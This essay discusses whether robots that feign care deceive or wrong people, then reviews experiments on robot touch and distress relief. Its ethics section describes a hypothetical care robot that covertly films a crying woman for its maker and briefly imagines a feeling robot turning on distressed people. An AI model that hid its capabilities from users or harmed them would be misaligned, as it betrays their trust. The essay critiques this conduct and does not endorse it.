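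On Danaher's view, the stroking wrongs nobody, but the averted face wrongs the woman because she reasonably takes it to mean that nothing is watching her. It is also worse than a concealed camera in a shop, because the company sold the robot as her carer. The wrong lies in leading her to think that nobody is keeping a record, and then using that record for someone else's benefit. Sensing her isn't wrong in itself, since any robot that times its touch well has to sense something.

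If the footage goes only to a night nurse, who then comes and sits with the woman, the robot has still hidden something, but in her interest. Danaher's stricter rules mainly target concealment that works against the user. If she knew about the camera and had agreed to it, the robot would not be hiding an ability, though it is hard to say whether someone in tears can agree to anything.

A different difficulty arises if she met the robot ten minutes ago in an emergency department, because they have no shared history and so no bond to dissolve. Danaher answers that the law already requires loyalty in some professional relationships, such as between lawyers and clients, and could require it of robots or the companies behind them. Professional loyalty fits a robot that does a nurse's job better than friendship does.

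Danaher's verdict on the recording seems right, but he also says that if all relationships with robots are fake, we can't easily explain what is so bad about a robot's betrayal. That doesn't follow, because a fake relationship can still involve real trust. A woman who discovers that her close friend was an undercover police officer will say that he betrayed her, even though the friendship was fake from the start, since she trusted him and he exploited that trust. Turkle or the Sparrows could therefore accept everything Danaher says about the hidden camera without accepting his leniency about the stroking.

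In this example, the stroking is hard to separate from the filming. The woman cries longer and says more because the hand is gentle, which gives the manufacturer its footage. A feigned feeling might be harmless alone, but it becomes part of the trick when a company uses it to get something from her.

### What is left of the objection

If expressing care means showing an inner state, the objection succeeds against any robot that feels nothing. Coghlan does not argue otherwise. Danaher thinks a robot's behaviour can settle how we should treat it, but only if that behaviour is far richer than robots can now manage. Whether the robot's failure to express care wrongs anyone remains open, and depends on what the person believed and what they lost as a result.

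If expressing care means that the recipient reads the act as caring, the objection makes researchers' results hard to interpret. An engineer would see a high score on "the robot cared about me" as a success, but Sharkey and Sharkey may see it as evidence of deception. The score alone doesn't settle the question, because a person who believes that the robot is sorry for her and a person who is enjoying a convincing performance may give the same answer. To distinguish them, an experimenter would have to ask separately what participants thought the robot felt.

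When a robot relays a person's care, most of the objection no longer applies, because someone does care. The recipient can still credit the wrong party, however. Danaher uses the example of *Cyrano de Bergerac*, in which Roxane falls in love with handsome Christian because of letters Cyrano wrote for him, and suggests always asking whose motives a robot's signals serve. The child who credits the robot bear with her grandfather's affection makes the same mistake, though a fairly harmless one. The ward robot that offers tissues to anyone in tears is harder to judge, because its gesture suggests to a patient that someone has noticed her when no one has.

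### Telling the person that the robot feels nothing

If a robot's gesture is wrong because it gives people a false belief, one remedy is to correct the belief. Under a set of British principles for robotics, it should be clear that a robot is a machine. Matthias Scheutz, who studies how people and robots interact, has suggested a law requiring robots to continually remind people that robots are machines without emotions. Sharkey and Sharkey doubt that this would work. They think people might become attached anyway, and that the reminders could spoil the relief someone gets from a robot pet.

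The effect of disclosure depends on the source of the comfort. If the comfort came from believing that the robot was sorry, an effective disclosure ends the deception and most of the comfort. If it came from warmth and pressure, or from an immediate reaction to a humanlike gesture, the person can know the truth and still feel better. Danaher cites Luisa Damiano and Paul Dumouchel, who argue that such immediate reactions don't rest on false beliefs. Sparrow and Sparrow would still call the reaction a kind of delusion, but that is too strict, since a man can jump at a horror film without believing the monster is real.

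So telling people that a robot feels nothing removes the deception for those who take it in, but the timing matters. A robot that announced this while holding a sobbing man's hand would be absurd and perhaps cruel, so someone should explain it earlier, when he is calm. The robot should then do nothing that contradicts the explanation. Words are riskier than gestures here. Lim and Yalçin (2026), in *Your Robot Will Feel You Now*, imagine a robot that tells someone it is sorry they had a bad day, and the person asking, "Do you really feel sorry?" A robot can avoid that question by holding out a tissue and saying that a nurse is on her way, as long as this is true. Honest explanations by care staff will not help much if the sales brochure has promised unconditional love.

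Disclosure works worst for people with dementia, who may not understand it or may forget it within minutes. If a patient thinks a robot cat is alive, staff then have to either correct her, which may upset her, or let her go on believing it. Swedish guidance is strict about telling the truth. Sharkey and Sharkey would presumably ask which course does less harm.

Some objections remain even when no one is deceived. A family that openly sends a robot to comfort a grieving grandmother hasn't deceived her, but she may still feel insulted. Sparrow and Sparrow think that putting robots in such roles shows a gross lack of respect for older people. Honesty also doesn't make anyone responsible for the gesture. In *Social Robots and Society*, Nyholm and colleagues (2023) describe an imaginary care robot that gives an older woman bad advice about what to wear, and she falls ill as a result. The company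 denies responsibility, citing the small print.

Sparrow and Sparrow propose more than disclosure. They would gather a representative group of older people, give them time and access to experts on both sides, and ask whether they want robot carers. They insist that the choice mustn't be between a robot and nobody, because there are other options, including shorter visits from human carers or more public money for care. This is a fair challenge to anyone who defends a robot's touch by saying the alternative is no touch. It is less useful to a care home manager who has one member of staff for thirty residents tonight and can't change the budget.

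### If some machines did feel

All these arguments assume that the robot feels nothing, but whether AI systems do or could feel anything is disputed. Coghlan assumes that robots won't be conscious in the foreseeable future. Lim and Yalçin describe an attempt to build something like feeling from the bottom up. The robot had physical states that stood in for distress, such as a low battery or overheated motors, and it learned from people who praised, scolded and comforted it. They don't claim to have settled whether such a robot feels.

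If some robots felt real concern, Sparrow and Sparrow say, there would presumably be nothing wrong with relationships with them. But a machine might have some feelings and still not be sorry for the person whose hand it was stroking, particularly if a separate scripted routine moved the arm. Lim and Yalçin point out that a robot that could truly feel sorry might have to be capable of suffering. Building one could mean inflicting pain on it, and a machine that wanted to reduce its own pain might turn against the distressed people causing it.

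## Whether people see care in a robot's touch or gesture

Researchers have run experiments to find out whether people see concern in a machine that feels none. In some, a robot touches participants, who answer questions afterwards. In others, participants watch a video or read a comic strip in which a robot touches somebody else. Videos are cheaper and reach more people, but viewers don't feel the touch. The participants were volunteers with no particular reason to be upset, so the results mostly show how calm people judge a robot that is meant to comfort.

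### People whom a robot touched

Chen and colleagues tried their nursing robot, Cody, on 56 students at Georgia Tech, most of them engineers. Cody has two jointed arms on a wheeled base, and several students said afterwards that it needed a head or a face. Each student lay on a hospital bed without knowing the robot would touch them. Cody then stroked the student's forearm with its paddle, moving 14 centimetres and back at about 4 centimetres a second.

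Half the students heard the robot say that it was cleaning them, and the other half heard it say, "Everything will be all right, you are doing well." In each group, some heard this before the robot touched them and others only after.

Of the 28 students in the comfort group, 10 agreed that they would have preferred the robot not to touch them, compared with 1 of the 28 in the cleaning group. The comfort group also enjoyed the touch less and thought it less necessary, although on average both groups were willing to let the robot touch them again.

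The students also rated the statement "The robot cares about me" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The comfort group averaged 2.9 and the cleaning group 3.2, a difference that could easily be chance, so the stroke came across as no more caring with kind words than with words about cleaning. Both averages are below the neutral point of 4, so the average student didn't think the robot cared in either case. The two groups also felt about equally reassured, at 3.5 and 3.6.

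That is the most direct test here of whether people see care in a robot's touch, but it has some weaknesses. The participants were healthy students on a laboratory bed who had no need for comfort, and Chen and colleagues say it is unclear whether someone who needed comfort would like the touch more or less. Participants may also have preferred the cleaning touch partly because the robot explained it, whereas the comforting speech never mentioned the touch. The comfort group was somewhat more confused about why the robot was touching them, though the difference was not statistically significant, and the researchers had already excluded six people who misunderstood its purpose.

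Chen and colleagues cite a study of older patients in Northern Ireland who felt comfortable when a human nurse touched their arm or shoulder for a practical reason, but not when the touch was affective. Some of the students' coolness may be the ordinary wariness people feel when a stranger touches them without needing to.

Chen and colleagues had also expected people to prefer a spoken warning. But students who heard the robot speak before it touched them reported more arousal and a less positive mood than those who heard it speak afterwards, and were more inclined to wish it hadn't touched them. Only the difference in arousal remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of questions.

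Skin conductance, which rises when people sweat because they are alert or excited, suggests why. In the 40 students with usable recordings, it jumped at whatever the robot did first, whether that was speaking or reaching out. The moving arm had therefore already warned the students who heard nothing, while the voice, coming after a long silence, startled people. One student complained that it was "thundering". Eleven of the 28 students who got no spoken warning said they would have liked a warning. A quieter voice or some small talk beforehand might have reversed the result, so the result is a poor reason to let robots touch people unannounced.

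People seem to react more kindly to Pepper, a child-height humanoid. In *Tactile Interaction with a Humanoid Robot*, Zhou, Kornher and colleagues (2021) seated 21 adults in front of one in a German university library. Pepper asked them to touch its hand, to point at its hand, and to lay their own hand on a table so that it could touch it. The researchers also wanted to know how people react to intimate areas, so Pepper asked participants to touch and point at its buttocks. It asked permission to touch theirs too, but never did so.

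Afterwards, 15 of the 21 chose Pepper touching their hand as the friendliest part of the session. But for the most comfortable part, more people (eight) chose touching Pepper's hand themselves than any other answer. A person can apparently find a robot's touch friendly and still be more comfortable touching the robot themselves. In earlier work that Zhou and colleagues cite, people who touched a robot found it friendlier than people who let it touch them, so it isn't settled which kind of touch seems friendlier.

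The skin conductance results are hard to interpret. On average, people responded similarly whether they touched Pepper, pointed at it or received requests from it. Peaks built up faster when Pepper took the initiative (1.3 seconds against 1.9), which Zhou and colleagues think may reflect alertness to an unpredictable partner. But the peaks were higher when people reached out to Pepper, even though 16 of the 21 said they felt more aroused when the robot took the initiative. Half of the robot's "touches" consisted only of an awkward question about buttocks. Skin conductance rises with both alarm and pleasure, so it can't show by itself whether anyone felt cared for, and Pepper wasn't trying to comfort anyone in this experiment.

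The form of the touch affects which emotion it seems to fit. Researchers in Kyoto used ERICA, an android with a woman's face, silicone skin and gloved hands. 22 Japanese adults sat beside it one at a time while it acted out happiness or sadness with its face and voice, first without touching them and then while touching their hand. The touch lasted half a second or two seconds, was a pat or a still contact, and used the fingers or the whole hand. Participants compared each version with the performance without touch.

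A short touch or a pat seemed stronger and more natural when ERICA expressed happiness, while a long or still touch did when it expressed sadness. People preferred fingers to the whole hand for both emotions. If this carries over to comforting, a robot that pats a crying man's hand may seem cheerful to him, and it would do better to rest its fingers there for a while. This is a guess, because ERICA was acting out its own sadness, and nobody rated whether it seemed sorry for the person it touched.

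Ren and colleagues asked people to use touch to express comfort, love, anger and other feelings to iCub, a humanoid with touch sensors across its body. The 30 people in the analysis reported feeling closer to the robot afterwards, and about 30% said that their relationship with it had changed, although it had not touched them. So part of what people feel towards a robot may come from their own gestures rather than from anything it does. But each person spent about an hour with iCub, and there was no comparison group that spent the hour without touching it, so the time together may explain some of the closeness.

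### People who watched or imagined the touch

Experimenters usually have to get people's consent before a robot touches them, which takes away the spontaneity of an ordinary touch. Videos avoid this problem, and there is evidence that onlookers interpret a touch between two people much as the people involved do. Arnold and Scheutz (2018) relied on this evidence in *Observing Robot Touch in Context*, for which they made videos of a robot touching a worker's back.

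In the videos, a person is typing at a computer when the screen goes black. A large, remotely controlled robot called PR2 either reassures the person ("That's OK, I know how to fix this") or snaps, "What did you do?" In half the versions, it also touches them gently on the back. Each of 332 American adults watched one version and then answered twelve questions about the robot.

When the robot put a hand on the person's back, viewers rated it higher on most of the questions, including whether it looked out for the person and whether it went out of its way to help. This was true even when the robot was rude. But on one of the questions closest to care, whether the person's needs and desires were very important to the robot, only kind words clearly raised the score.

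Gender mainly affected how competent the robot seemed. On a scale from 1 to 5, viewers' confidence in its skills averaged 3.92 when it touched a male worker and 3.28 when it didn't. For a female worker, the averages were 3.69 with touch and 3.79 without. Women viewers had less confidence in the robot when it touched the female worker (3.75) than when it didn't (4.03). PR2 spoke in a masculine voice, and Arnold and Scheutz suggest that viewers may have seen its touch as a man touching a female colleague at work. They can't confirm this because they didn't test a feminine voice. Touch raised the combined ratings on the eight questions about the robot's attitude to the person, whether the worker was a man or a woman.

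In *Physical Touch from a Robot Caregiver*, Mazursky, DeVoe and Sebo showed 163 Americans videos of a robot with a young male patient in a clinic. In one video the robot took his temperature, and in the other it responded to his worry about frequent migraines. Some viewers saw the small humanoid NAO and others saw Stretch, a slim wheeled machine with a single arm. In the versions with touch, the robot held his wrist in the temperature scene and patted his arm to comfort him in the migraine scene. In the versions without touch, it hovered above his forearm in the first scene and only turned towards him in the second. The researchers also varied whether it spoke sympathetically or in a businesslike way.

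Viewers rated the temperature-taking touch 7.3 out of 9 for appropriateness and the comforting pat 4.5, a difference of about 1.3 standard deviations, well above the usual threshold for a large effect. Several viewers called the pat "creepy". Viewers overall also rated the quality of care higher in the temperature video.

In a study by Mazursky and colleagues, people who saw a robot touch a patient rated it warmer, more competent and less discomforting than people who saw it hold back. The warmth ratings cover two videos, one comforting scene and one practical, and the robot wasn't rated reliably warmer in the comforting one. The study therefore showed that a robot seems a little warmer when it touches a patient for either reason, but not that people see care in a comforting pat.

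The rise in warmth was also slight, from 4.15 to 4.52, or about 0.16 standard deviations. It is probably less certain than reported, because the analysis seems to have counted each viewer's rating of each adjective as if it came from a different person. The published figures imply close to 2,000 data points from 163 people.

The robot's words mattered more than its touch. Touch made NAO seem warmer (4.2 to 4.9) but made no reliable difference to Stretch. Sympathetic speech raised warmth ratings from 3.9 to 4.75. It suited NAO, and it made Stretch seem warmer (4.4 against 3.9), but viewers found Stretch less competent and more unsettling when it spoke sympathetically than when it was businesslike. Designers of robots with bare metal arms may therefore have to choose between making them seem kind and making them seem competent.

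In both video studies, viewers watched a robot interact with a stranger. Valori, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Propensity to trust shapes perceptions of comforting touch*, instead asked 152 adults of 33 nationalities to imagine a friendship. They showed them comic strips about two friends who live together, either two women or a woman and Pepper. One friend says she is sad, the other puts a hand on her arm, and the sad friend returns the touch. In one of the strips, Pepper is the sad friend and the woman comforts it.

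Participants found the touch less realistic, less appropriate and less pleasant when one of the friends was the robot Pepper, and least of all when Pepper was the one needing comfort. They also trusted Pepper less than the women, particularly in its ability to help. When the sad friend touched back, participants judged the pair to be in a less negative state, but this effect was smaller if one of them was Pepper.

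People who generally trust technology rated the robot's touch higher, which narrowed the gap between Pepper and the human friend. Valori and colleagues take this as a sign that people must trust a partner before they can welcome its touch. A simpler explanation is that people who like technology may rate a robot highly whatever it is doing. A comic in which Pepper offers sympathy without touching anyone would have helped to separate the two explanations, but the researchers left it out to keep the design simple.

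### Gestures without touch, and offered objects

The case for comforting gestures depends partly on the idea that a humanoid robot looks cold if it stands still beside someone who is crying. Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues (2026), in *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior*, compared a moving robot with a still one, but nobody in their experiment was crying.

Fifty men talked with the robot Pepper in an experiment that lasted about two and a half hours. A hidden operator ran the robot from a script. For half of the men, Pepper made eye contact, nodded, gestured and murmured "uh-huh" as it listened. For the other half, it followed the same script without moving. The men chatted with it about travel or music and made decisions with it, such as which item would be most useful on a desert island. After two smooth rounds, Pepper began to interrupt, wander off the subject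 and defend its choices with bad logic.

In Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes*, men engaged more deeply with an expressive version of the Pepper robot, which is some support for giving a care robot gestures. But once the robot began making errors, trust fell for both versions, and the robot's influence on the men's choices dropped by more than half.

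The men seemed to take the two robots' errors differently. When the expressive robot made a mistake, activity rose in two areas at the front of the brain that people use to notice broken norms and work out what others intend. The researchers didn't see this pattern with the motionless robot. They conclude that the men treated the expressive robot's mistakes as bad manners and the motionless robot's as a glitch. Men with more oxytocin during the expressive robot's errors trusted it less and took its advice less often. The hormone is usually associated with bonding, but the researchers interpret it as a sign of wariness in this setting. The analysis linking brain activity, oxytocin and trust was exploratory.

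This result both supports and weakens the argument from stillness. The men's reaction to the motionless Pepper gives some support to the suspicion that people see a still humanoid as switched off rather than cold. Gestures encourage people to judge a robot by social standards, which it would fail if it nodded sympathetically while confusing the dead husband with a living son. A robot that often misunderstands people might therefore be kinder if it gestured less.

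The finding may not extend that far. Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues (2026), in *When expressive humanoid robots are awkward, people become wary*, point out that all the participants were young men and that they tested only one robot design. The conversations were about holidays and paintings, and the questionnaires covered trust and rapport, so the study doesn't show whether Pepper's nods made it seem to care about anyone.

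Some touch experiments also include gestures. In Mazursky and colleagues' no-touch videos, the robot turned towards the worried patient. Across both scenes, viewers rated the quality of care about the same whether or not the robot touched the patient. So turning to face someone and saying something sympathetic may convey most of the care that a pat would, with less risk of seeming creepy. This is only a hint, because the researchers didn't set out to test it and their comparison also includes the temperature scene.

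People react to a robot reaching out even before it touches them. The students' skin conductance rose about as much when Cody silently extended its arm as when it spoke. A robot that opens its arms or holds something out will therefore probably get a person's attention. The person may not welcome the gesture, though, since the students' arousal could have been curiosity or alarm.

None of the experiments described here had a robot offer a tissue, a drink or a blanket to somebody sad. Engineers do study how robots hand things to people, and some of what they learn should transfer, such as when people recognise an offer and how a robot should time its movements. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment in which Cakmak and colleagues varied the position and timing of a robot's arm to find ways to make it clearer that the robot was handing something over. This is harder when a robot offers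 a tissue, because someone who is crying may not be looking at its hand.

Experiments in which robots hand people objects can't show whether someone who is crying feels that anyone has noticed their tears. In the experiment by Cakmak and colleagues, the experimenter told participants beforehand that the robot would hand them an object, so they didn't need to work out why it was reaching towards them. A man crying in a hospital corridor has to work out why a robot is holding a tissue in front of him, and he may think it is being kind or tidying up.

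Offering a tissue may work better than a pat. Both Cody's students and the viewers of the clinic videos preferred a touch with a practical purpose, and a tissue has one. It also needs little explanation, and a person can ignore it more easily than a hand already on their arm. Researchers could test this by showing people a sad film and then having the same robot offer a tissue, pat them or do nothing. They would need to ask whether the robot seemed to care as well as whether people liked what it did, because Cody's students were mostly content with the touch but didn't think the robot cared about them.

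### Why the results differ

In some studies people seem to welcome a robot's touch, and in others they seem to find it creepy. One possible reason is that feeling a touch is different from watching one. A viewer who approves of a robot patting an office worker is judging how the robot treats someone else, and may not want to be patted. Valori and colleagues cite evidence that watching a touch produces brain activity similar to feeling it, but they accept that this may not hold for robots, because few people have felt a robot's touch.

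Still, the difference between feeling and watching a touch can't explain all the results. Students who felt Cody's paddle and viewers who watched NAO and Stretch both found practical touch better than comforting touch. To isolate the effect of watching, researchers would have to use the same robot and gesture with both groups, and none of these experiments did.

The robot's looks probably matter more. Mazursky and colleagues provide the best evidence, because they gave NAO and Stretch the same voice and script, and viewers found only NAO warmer when it touched the patient. In other studies, the robots differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of looks. Cody was a large machine that leaned over students who were lying down. People sat at a table with Pepper, and 12 of the 21 participants in the library thought of it as a child. A childlike robot that touches someone's hand may be easier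 to like than a faceless one that rubs their arm. However, hospital patients spend much of their time lying down, so the conditions that suited Pepper may be hard to reproduce in hospitals.

What people believe about a robot's purpose can change how they react to the same touch, as it did with Cody's stroke. *Friendly or hostile?*, from the German research centre Science of Intelligence, reports a similar effect for faces. When researchers told people that a robot behaved helpfully or harmfully, people began to see emotions and intentions in its face, although the face hadn't changed. In the office videos, the robot that touched the worker was fixing his broken computer, so its purpose was plain. The arm-pat in the clinic was meant only to comfort, and viewers who expect medical robots to do technical work may not have known how to interpret it.

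Responses to the same touch also varied with people's attitudes. Students who were more open to the idea of emotions in robots were more willing to let Cody touch them again, averaging 6.3 out of 7 against 5.5 for the rest. Chen and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which an on-screen character squeezed people's hands through an air-filled device. People who were receptive to touch from others tended to feel they had a better working relationship with the character when it squeezed their hand, while those who weren't receptive tended to feel they had a worse one. These trends were weak, but they suggest that an average can hide some people who feel comforted and others who feel intruded on.

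Culture is the least supported explanation for why people respond differently to a robot's touch. Nakagawa and colleagues, working in Japan, found that people worked longer at a dull task when a small robot touched and wiped their hand, and thought it friendlier than a robot that didn't touch them. Chen and colleagues got a less favorable response in Atlanta and list culture as a possible reason. But the Japanese participants were sitting up, were looking down at a cute robot on a table, and had taken its hand before it touched theirs. Any of these could explain the difference.

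The ERICA experiment can't show whether Japanese and American patients interpret a robot's touch differently, because all its participants were Japanese. The researchers found no gender differences either, but 22 participants were too few to rule them out. Valori and colleagues recruited widely but analysed people by how much they trusted others and technology, not by where they came from. Comparing Japanese and American patients would require testing the same robot at the same kind of bedside in both countries.

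## Whether a robot's touch relieves distress

Ratings of how caring a robot seems can't show whether its touch relieves distress, so researchers have to measure distress separately. The touch could calm someone who sees no care in it, as a heavy blanket might, or seem caring to someone who remains just as upset.

It is also hard to tell how much of any relief comes from the touch. Most upset people calm down eventually, and a soothing voice or company may help them calm down sooner. A fair test compares people the robot touches with similar people who get the same robot and the same words but no touch.

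### Robots and objects in the pooled evidence

Packheiser and colleagues' meta-analysis compared touch from people with touch from objects and robots. The effects on physical outcomes, such as pain and blood pressure, were similar (*g* = 0.56 for objects and robots and 0.51 for people). Relief from distress is mainly a mental outcome, and for mental outcomes, such as anxiety and depression, touch from objects and robots had a smaller effect (0.34) than touch from people (0.58). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person touched by an object or robot ended up in a better state of mind than about 63% of untouched people, compared with about 72% for human touch.

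These figures come from 85 randomised studies, mostly of adults, in which about 2,800 people received touch and about 2,600 didn't. The analysis put robots and other objects in one category. A separate analysis without the object studies included 71 of the 85, so the category contains about 14. The article's main text doesn't say how many of those used a robot. The 0.34 is therefore an average over an unknown mix of robots and other objects, and the effect of a robot's hand on a shoulder might be larger or smaller.

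The comparison with human touch is also uncertain. The gap in mental benefits was 0.24 (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.44). Packheiser and colleagues warn that this result was barely significant and, because they ran many tests, could be a false positive. The apparent similarity in physical outcomes is uncertain too, because the interval for objects and robots is wide, from 0.24 to 0.88.

If the gap is real, missing skin contact may explain it. If so, engineers could narrow the gap with warm, soft artificial skin. When people touched other people, the mental benefits were larger with skin-to-skin contact than without it, though the difference fell just short of significance. But people may instead benefit from knowing that somebody chose to touch them, which better materials wouldn't provide.

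Packheiser and colleagues found signs of missing studies, which matter particularly for robots because nearly all studies of robot touch are small. A small study reaches statistical significance only if its measured effect happens to be large, so if researchers publish only significant results, the pooled average comes out too high. Packheiser and colleagues think the bias is milder than it looks, because many studies measured several outcomes and reported the disappointing results along with the good ones.

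Larger samples wouldn't solve the problem of blinding. Patients in a drug trial don't know whether they have taken the drug or a dummy pill, but people know when they are being stroked, so some of the benefit may come from expecting to feel better. A novel robot might raise those expectations, or lead people to overstate the benefit out of politeness. The best researchers can do is conceal what they are comparing, for example by telling participants that the study is about something else.

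Most of the pooled studies also involved far more touch than a comforting robot would give, since a robot's pat lasts a few seconds. The median session lasted 20 minutes and the median course was four sessions. Very few sessions were shorter than five minutes, and Packheiser and colleagues say it is unclear whether very short ones are as effective.

### Two experiments with frightening films

Christian Willemse and colleagues in the Netherlands twice ran something close to the fair test, using NAO, a small plastic humanoid robot. They described the first test in *Affective and Behavioral Responses to Robot-Initiated Social Touch* (2017). Thirty-nine adults sat one at a time on a couch, with the robot on the armrest, and watched two short horror films, about 27 minutes in total. At eight set moments, NAO said something soothing, such as "Luckily, it's just a movie."

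NAO also rested its hand on the shoulder of 20 participants for 10 to 40 seconds each time. With the other 19, it moved its head and arms without touching them, so that both groups saw the movement and heard the motors. A hidden experimenter controlled the touches by moving a second NAO in another room, and the first robot copied its movements. The participants believed they were testing whether the robot could detect their emotions.

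The touch made no significant difference to anything the researchers measured. They recorded skin conductance, heart rate, breathing and the stress hormone cortisol, and asked people about their mood, the films and the robot. Participants who were touched were also no more willing to give part of a small bonus to the Red Cross when the robot asked.

One reason may be that the films didn't upset people enough. They raised skin conductance and worsened people's mood, but only three of the seven measures the researchers checked changed significantly from baseline, and cortisol wasn't one of them. That left little for a comforting touch to reduce. Willemse and colleagues also suspected that the touch itself was part of the reason, because the robot's hand was cool and mechanical and didn't stroke.

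Willemse and van Erp (2018), in *Social Touch in Human–Robot Interaction*, then used the same films with 67 adults aged 18 to 78 to test whether touch works better from a robot that people have got to know. Half the participants first chatted with NAO, played a memory game and a quiz with it, and heard its story about a colleague's accident. The rest did similar things with the experimenter while NAO fidgeted on the table. Then everyone watched the films, and NAO touched about half of each group.

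This time the heart rates differed. Around the eight soothing moments, heart rates in the touched group averaged 0.7 beats a minute below each person's baseline, taken during a calm underwater film, while those in the other group averaged 1.1 above. People who were touched also felt more intimacy with the robot, averaging 4.5 against 3.8. Getting to know NAO beforehand didn't strengthen either effect, and people who had done so found its touch more startling.

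The heart-rate gap of 1.8 beats a minute is an effect of about *g* = 0.63, calculated from the published averages and standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.1 to 1.15. That is a little above medium by the standards of psychology, but a change of two beats a minute is too small for a person to notice. Touched participants didn't report feeling calmer or less frightened than the others.

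The other bodily measures also give little evidence of relief. Skin conductance and breathing were about the same in both groups. Heart rate variability, which drops under stress, dropped in the touched group over the whole film and rose slightly in the untouched one. This is the opposite of what relief would produce, although the analysis of the whole film found no significant effect of touch overall. The evidence for a benefit comes from one measure out of several, and mostly from the second of the two films.

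### Why the two experiments might disagree

Willemse and van Erp think familiarity explains the better result in the second experiment. Its participants had all spent time near NAO and seen it move before the films, whereas those in the first met it just before the film began. The explanation is plausible, since an unfamiliar robot's touch may not be soothing during a horror film. But the second experiment had no group without this familiarity, so it can't show that time near NAO made the difference. It shows only that chatting with NAO added nothing to sitting near it.

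The groups also differed in other ways, any of which could have affected the results. For example, the second group was older, with an average age of 48 compared with 36.

The two studies' results may also differ only by chance. If touch really does lower heart rate by 0.63 standard deviations, an experiment with the first study's 36 usable recordings would still fail to detect the effect slightly more than half the time. One null result and one positive result are therefore about what we should expect from two experiments this small.

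The same two results could also occur if the touch does nothing and the second result was a fluke. Willemse and van Erp tested several sets of measures over several stretches of the film, which makes a chance finding more likely. *The touch of a robotic friend* (van der Hout, 2017), a master's thesis from the University of Twente, describes apparently the same experiment, with the same design and number of participants. It reports no evidence for any of its hypotheses, including the one about stress. If both documents analyse the same 67 people, finding a benefit depends on the method of analysis.

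A third experiment, comparing the robot that people have met with one they haven't, would be more useful than further argument about these two. It would need about 200 people, because with 100 in each group researchers would have about an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as 0.4 standard deviations.

### Feeling calmer without a calmer heart

In two field studies by van Minkelen and Konijn, participants did a stressful task and then spent time with an autonomous humanoid robot that comforted them. The researchers varied how humanlike the robot's design was and what it could do. Perceived stress fell after the interaction in every condition, but heart rate didn't.

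Van Minkelen and Konijn suggest that the robot's calming behaviour helped people see their situation differently. That may be right, but people usually feel better a few minutes after a stressful task anyway. All four versions of the experiment included a robot, so there was no group who sat alone for the same time to show how much of the relief would have happened without one. The lack of any difference between the versions fits either explanation.

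People in the study who were more receptive to touch did form a stronger bond with the robot. Similarly, in the earlier work on the hand-squeezing character, touch helped some people and put others off. These findings could be a reason for designers to find out who likes being touched before building a robot to touch them.

PsyPost's *Scientists show humans can catch fear from a breathing robot* describes the reverse pattern, which is closer to Willemse and van Erp's result. People touched a robot that simulated breathing while they watched a scary film. Calm, steady breathing lowered their heart rate and fast, fearful breathing raised it, but they mostly reported no difference in fear. The researchers called the effects "modest but reliable". The experiment is encouraging, but it is also a warning, because a robot's touch can pass on alarm as well as calm. A robot with a jerky arm or a whirring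 motor might alarm people by accident.

Neither heart rate nor self-report is obviously the right measure of comfort. Heart rate can fall because someone is sitting still or has lost interest in the film, and it is a poor guide to whether a grieving person feels less alone. What people report is closer to what comfort means, but politeness or expectation can influence it more easily. If a woman says the robot made her feel better but her heart rate hasn't changed, it would be odd to tell her she is mistaken. In a comparison between groups, though, her report is better evidence that touch helped if the untouched group had an equally pleasant time with the robot.

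### Stroking, kind words and pain

A stroke at the right speed and temperature should be more likely to relieve distress than a cool plastic hand resting on a shoulder. *Robot touch with speech boosts positive emotions* (Sawabe, Honda and colleagues, 2022) tested such a stroke on 31 Japanese volunteers with an average age of 23. In ten-second trials, the robot stroked 15 centimetres of each person's back through their clothes with a heated arm, spoke to them, or did both. It used phrases that nursing staff use, such as asking whether the person had slept well.

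People rated how pleasant they felt on a scale where 5 was neutral. Ratings averaged 6.5 when the robot stroked and spoke, 6.1 when it only stroked and 5.9 when it only spoke. The muscle that pulls the mouth into a smile was also most active when it did both, and people found that combination the most humanlike.

These improvements in mood were small, and nobody in the experiment was upset, so there was no distress to relieve. Skin conductance was higher when the robot stroked and spoke than when it only spoke, which suggests that people were more alert, not more relaxed. Someone in a panic could find that unwelcome, even if a bored student might enjoy it. The robot's questions may also have contributed, since it asked people whether they felt any pain and then didn't wait for an answer.

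Stroking may help more with pain. Howcroft and colleagues summarise an experiment by Nieda in which 37 students received electric shocks to the forearm and reported the strongest shock they would accept. They did this with no robot, with a robot arm stroking their forearm, and with the arm stroking while it spoke to them kindly. Stroking with speech relieved the pain more than stroking alone.

According to Nieda, stroking interferes with pain signals on their way to the brain, while the kind words improve people's mood. If so, the touch worked much like rubbing a bruised elbow, which helps whoever does the rubbing, and the comfort came from the speech. The comparison didn't include speech alone, so it can't show whether kind words without the arm would have worked as well.

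People can get pain relief by touching a robot themselves. *Touching the social robot PARO reduces pain perception and salivary oxytocin levels* describes a laboratory experiment with healthy adults and PARO, a furry robot seal. People who stroked PARO reported a larger fall in pain than people who only had it in the room, and both groups did better than people who never met it. The comparison with PARO's presence alone is useful because it separates the effect of touch from the effects of company and novelty. However, stroking an animal-like robot is very different from having a humanoid take your hand, and the person stroking the seal decides when to start and stop.

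The title also mentions a fall in oxytocin, the bonding hormone, but Howcroft and colleagues cite work in which long-term owners of LOVOT, a soft companion robot, had higher levels of it. Oxytocin studies could therefore support arguments for or against the claim that robots comfort people. We can't yet infer much from hormone levels in saliva about whether anybody felt better.

### Talking about a worry while a robot strokes your hand

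Most of these experiments mildly frighten or hurt people before trying to comfort them. *Humanoid Robot Touch May Influence Mood and Emotional Expression* (Nandi, 2026) reports on a recent Japanese experiment, published in *Scientific Reports*, that came closer to ordinary distress by asking people to talk about their own concerns.

Thirty people talked for 20 minutes about something that was troubling them with RoBoHoN, a small humanoid robot that is also a phone. For 16 of them, RoBoHoN stroked their hand with velvet at about 6 centimetres a second, a speed that suits the C-tactile fibres. The other 14 had the same kind of conversation without contact. The researchers excluded anyone who regularly practised yoga or mindfulness or who had great difficulty identifying their emotions. No participant met the criteria for a major depressive episode.

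The two groups didn't differ significantly on mood, distress about the concern, self-compassion or rapport with the robot. Within the touched group, negative moods fell after the conversation, and people used more emotional words.

The fall within the touched group doesn't show that the touch worked, because talking about a worry for 20 minutes can itself make people feel better. *Coping with Emotional Distress via Self-Disclosure to Robots* describes an online experiment in which people talked ten times over five weeks to a robot that couldn't touch them, and their mood improved after the conversations. People also tend to volunteer their worries when they feel bad, and that feeling usually fades on its own.

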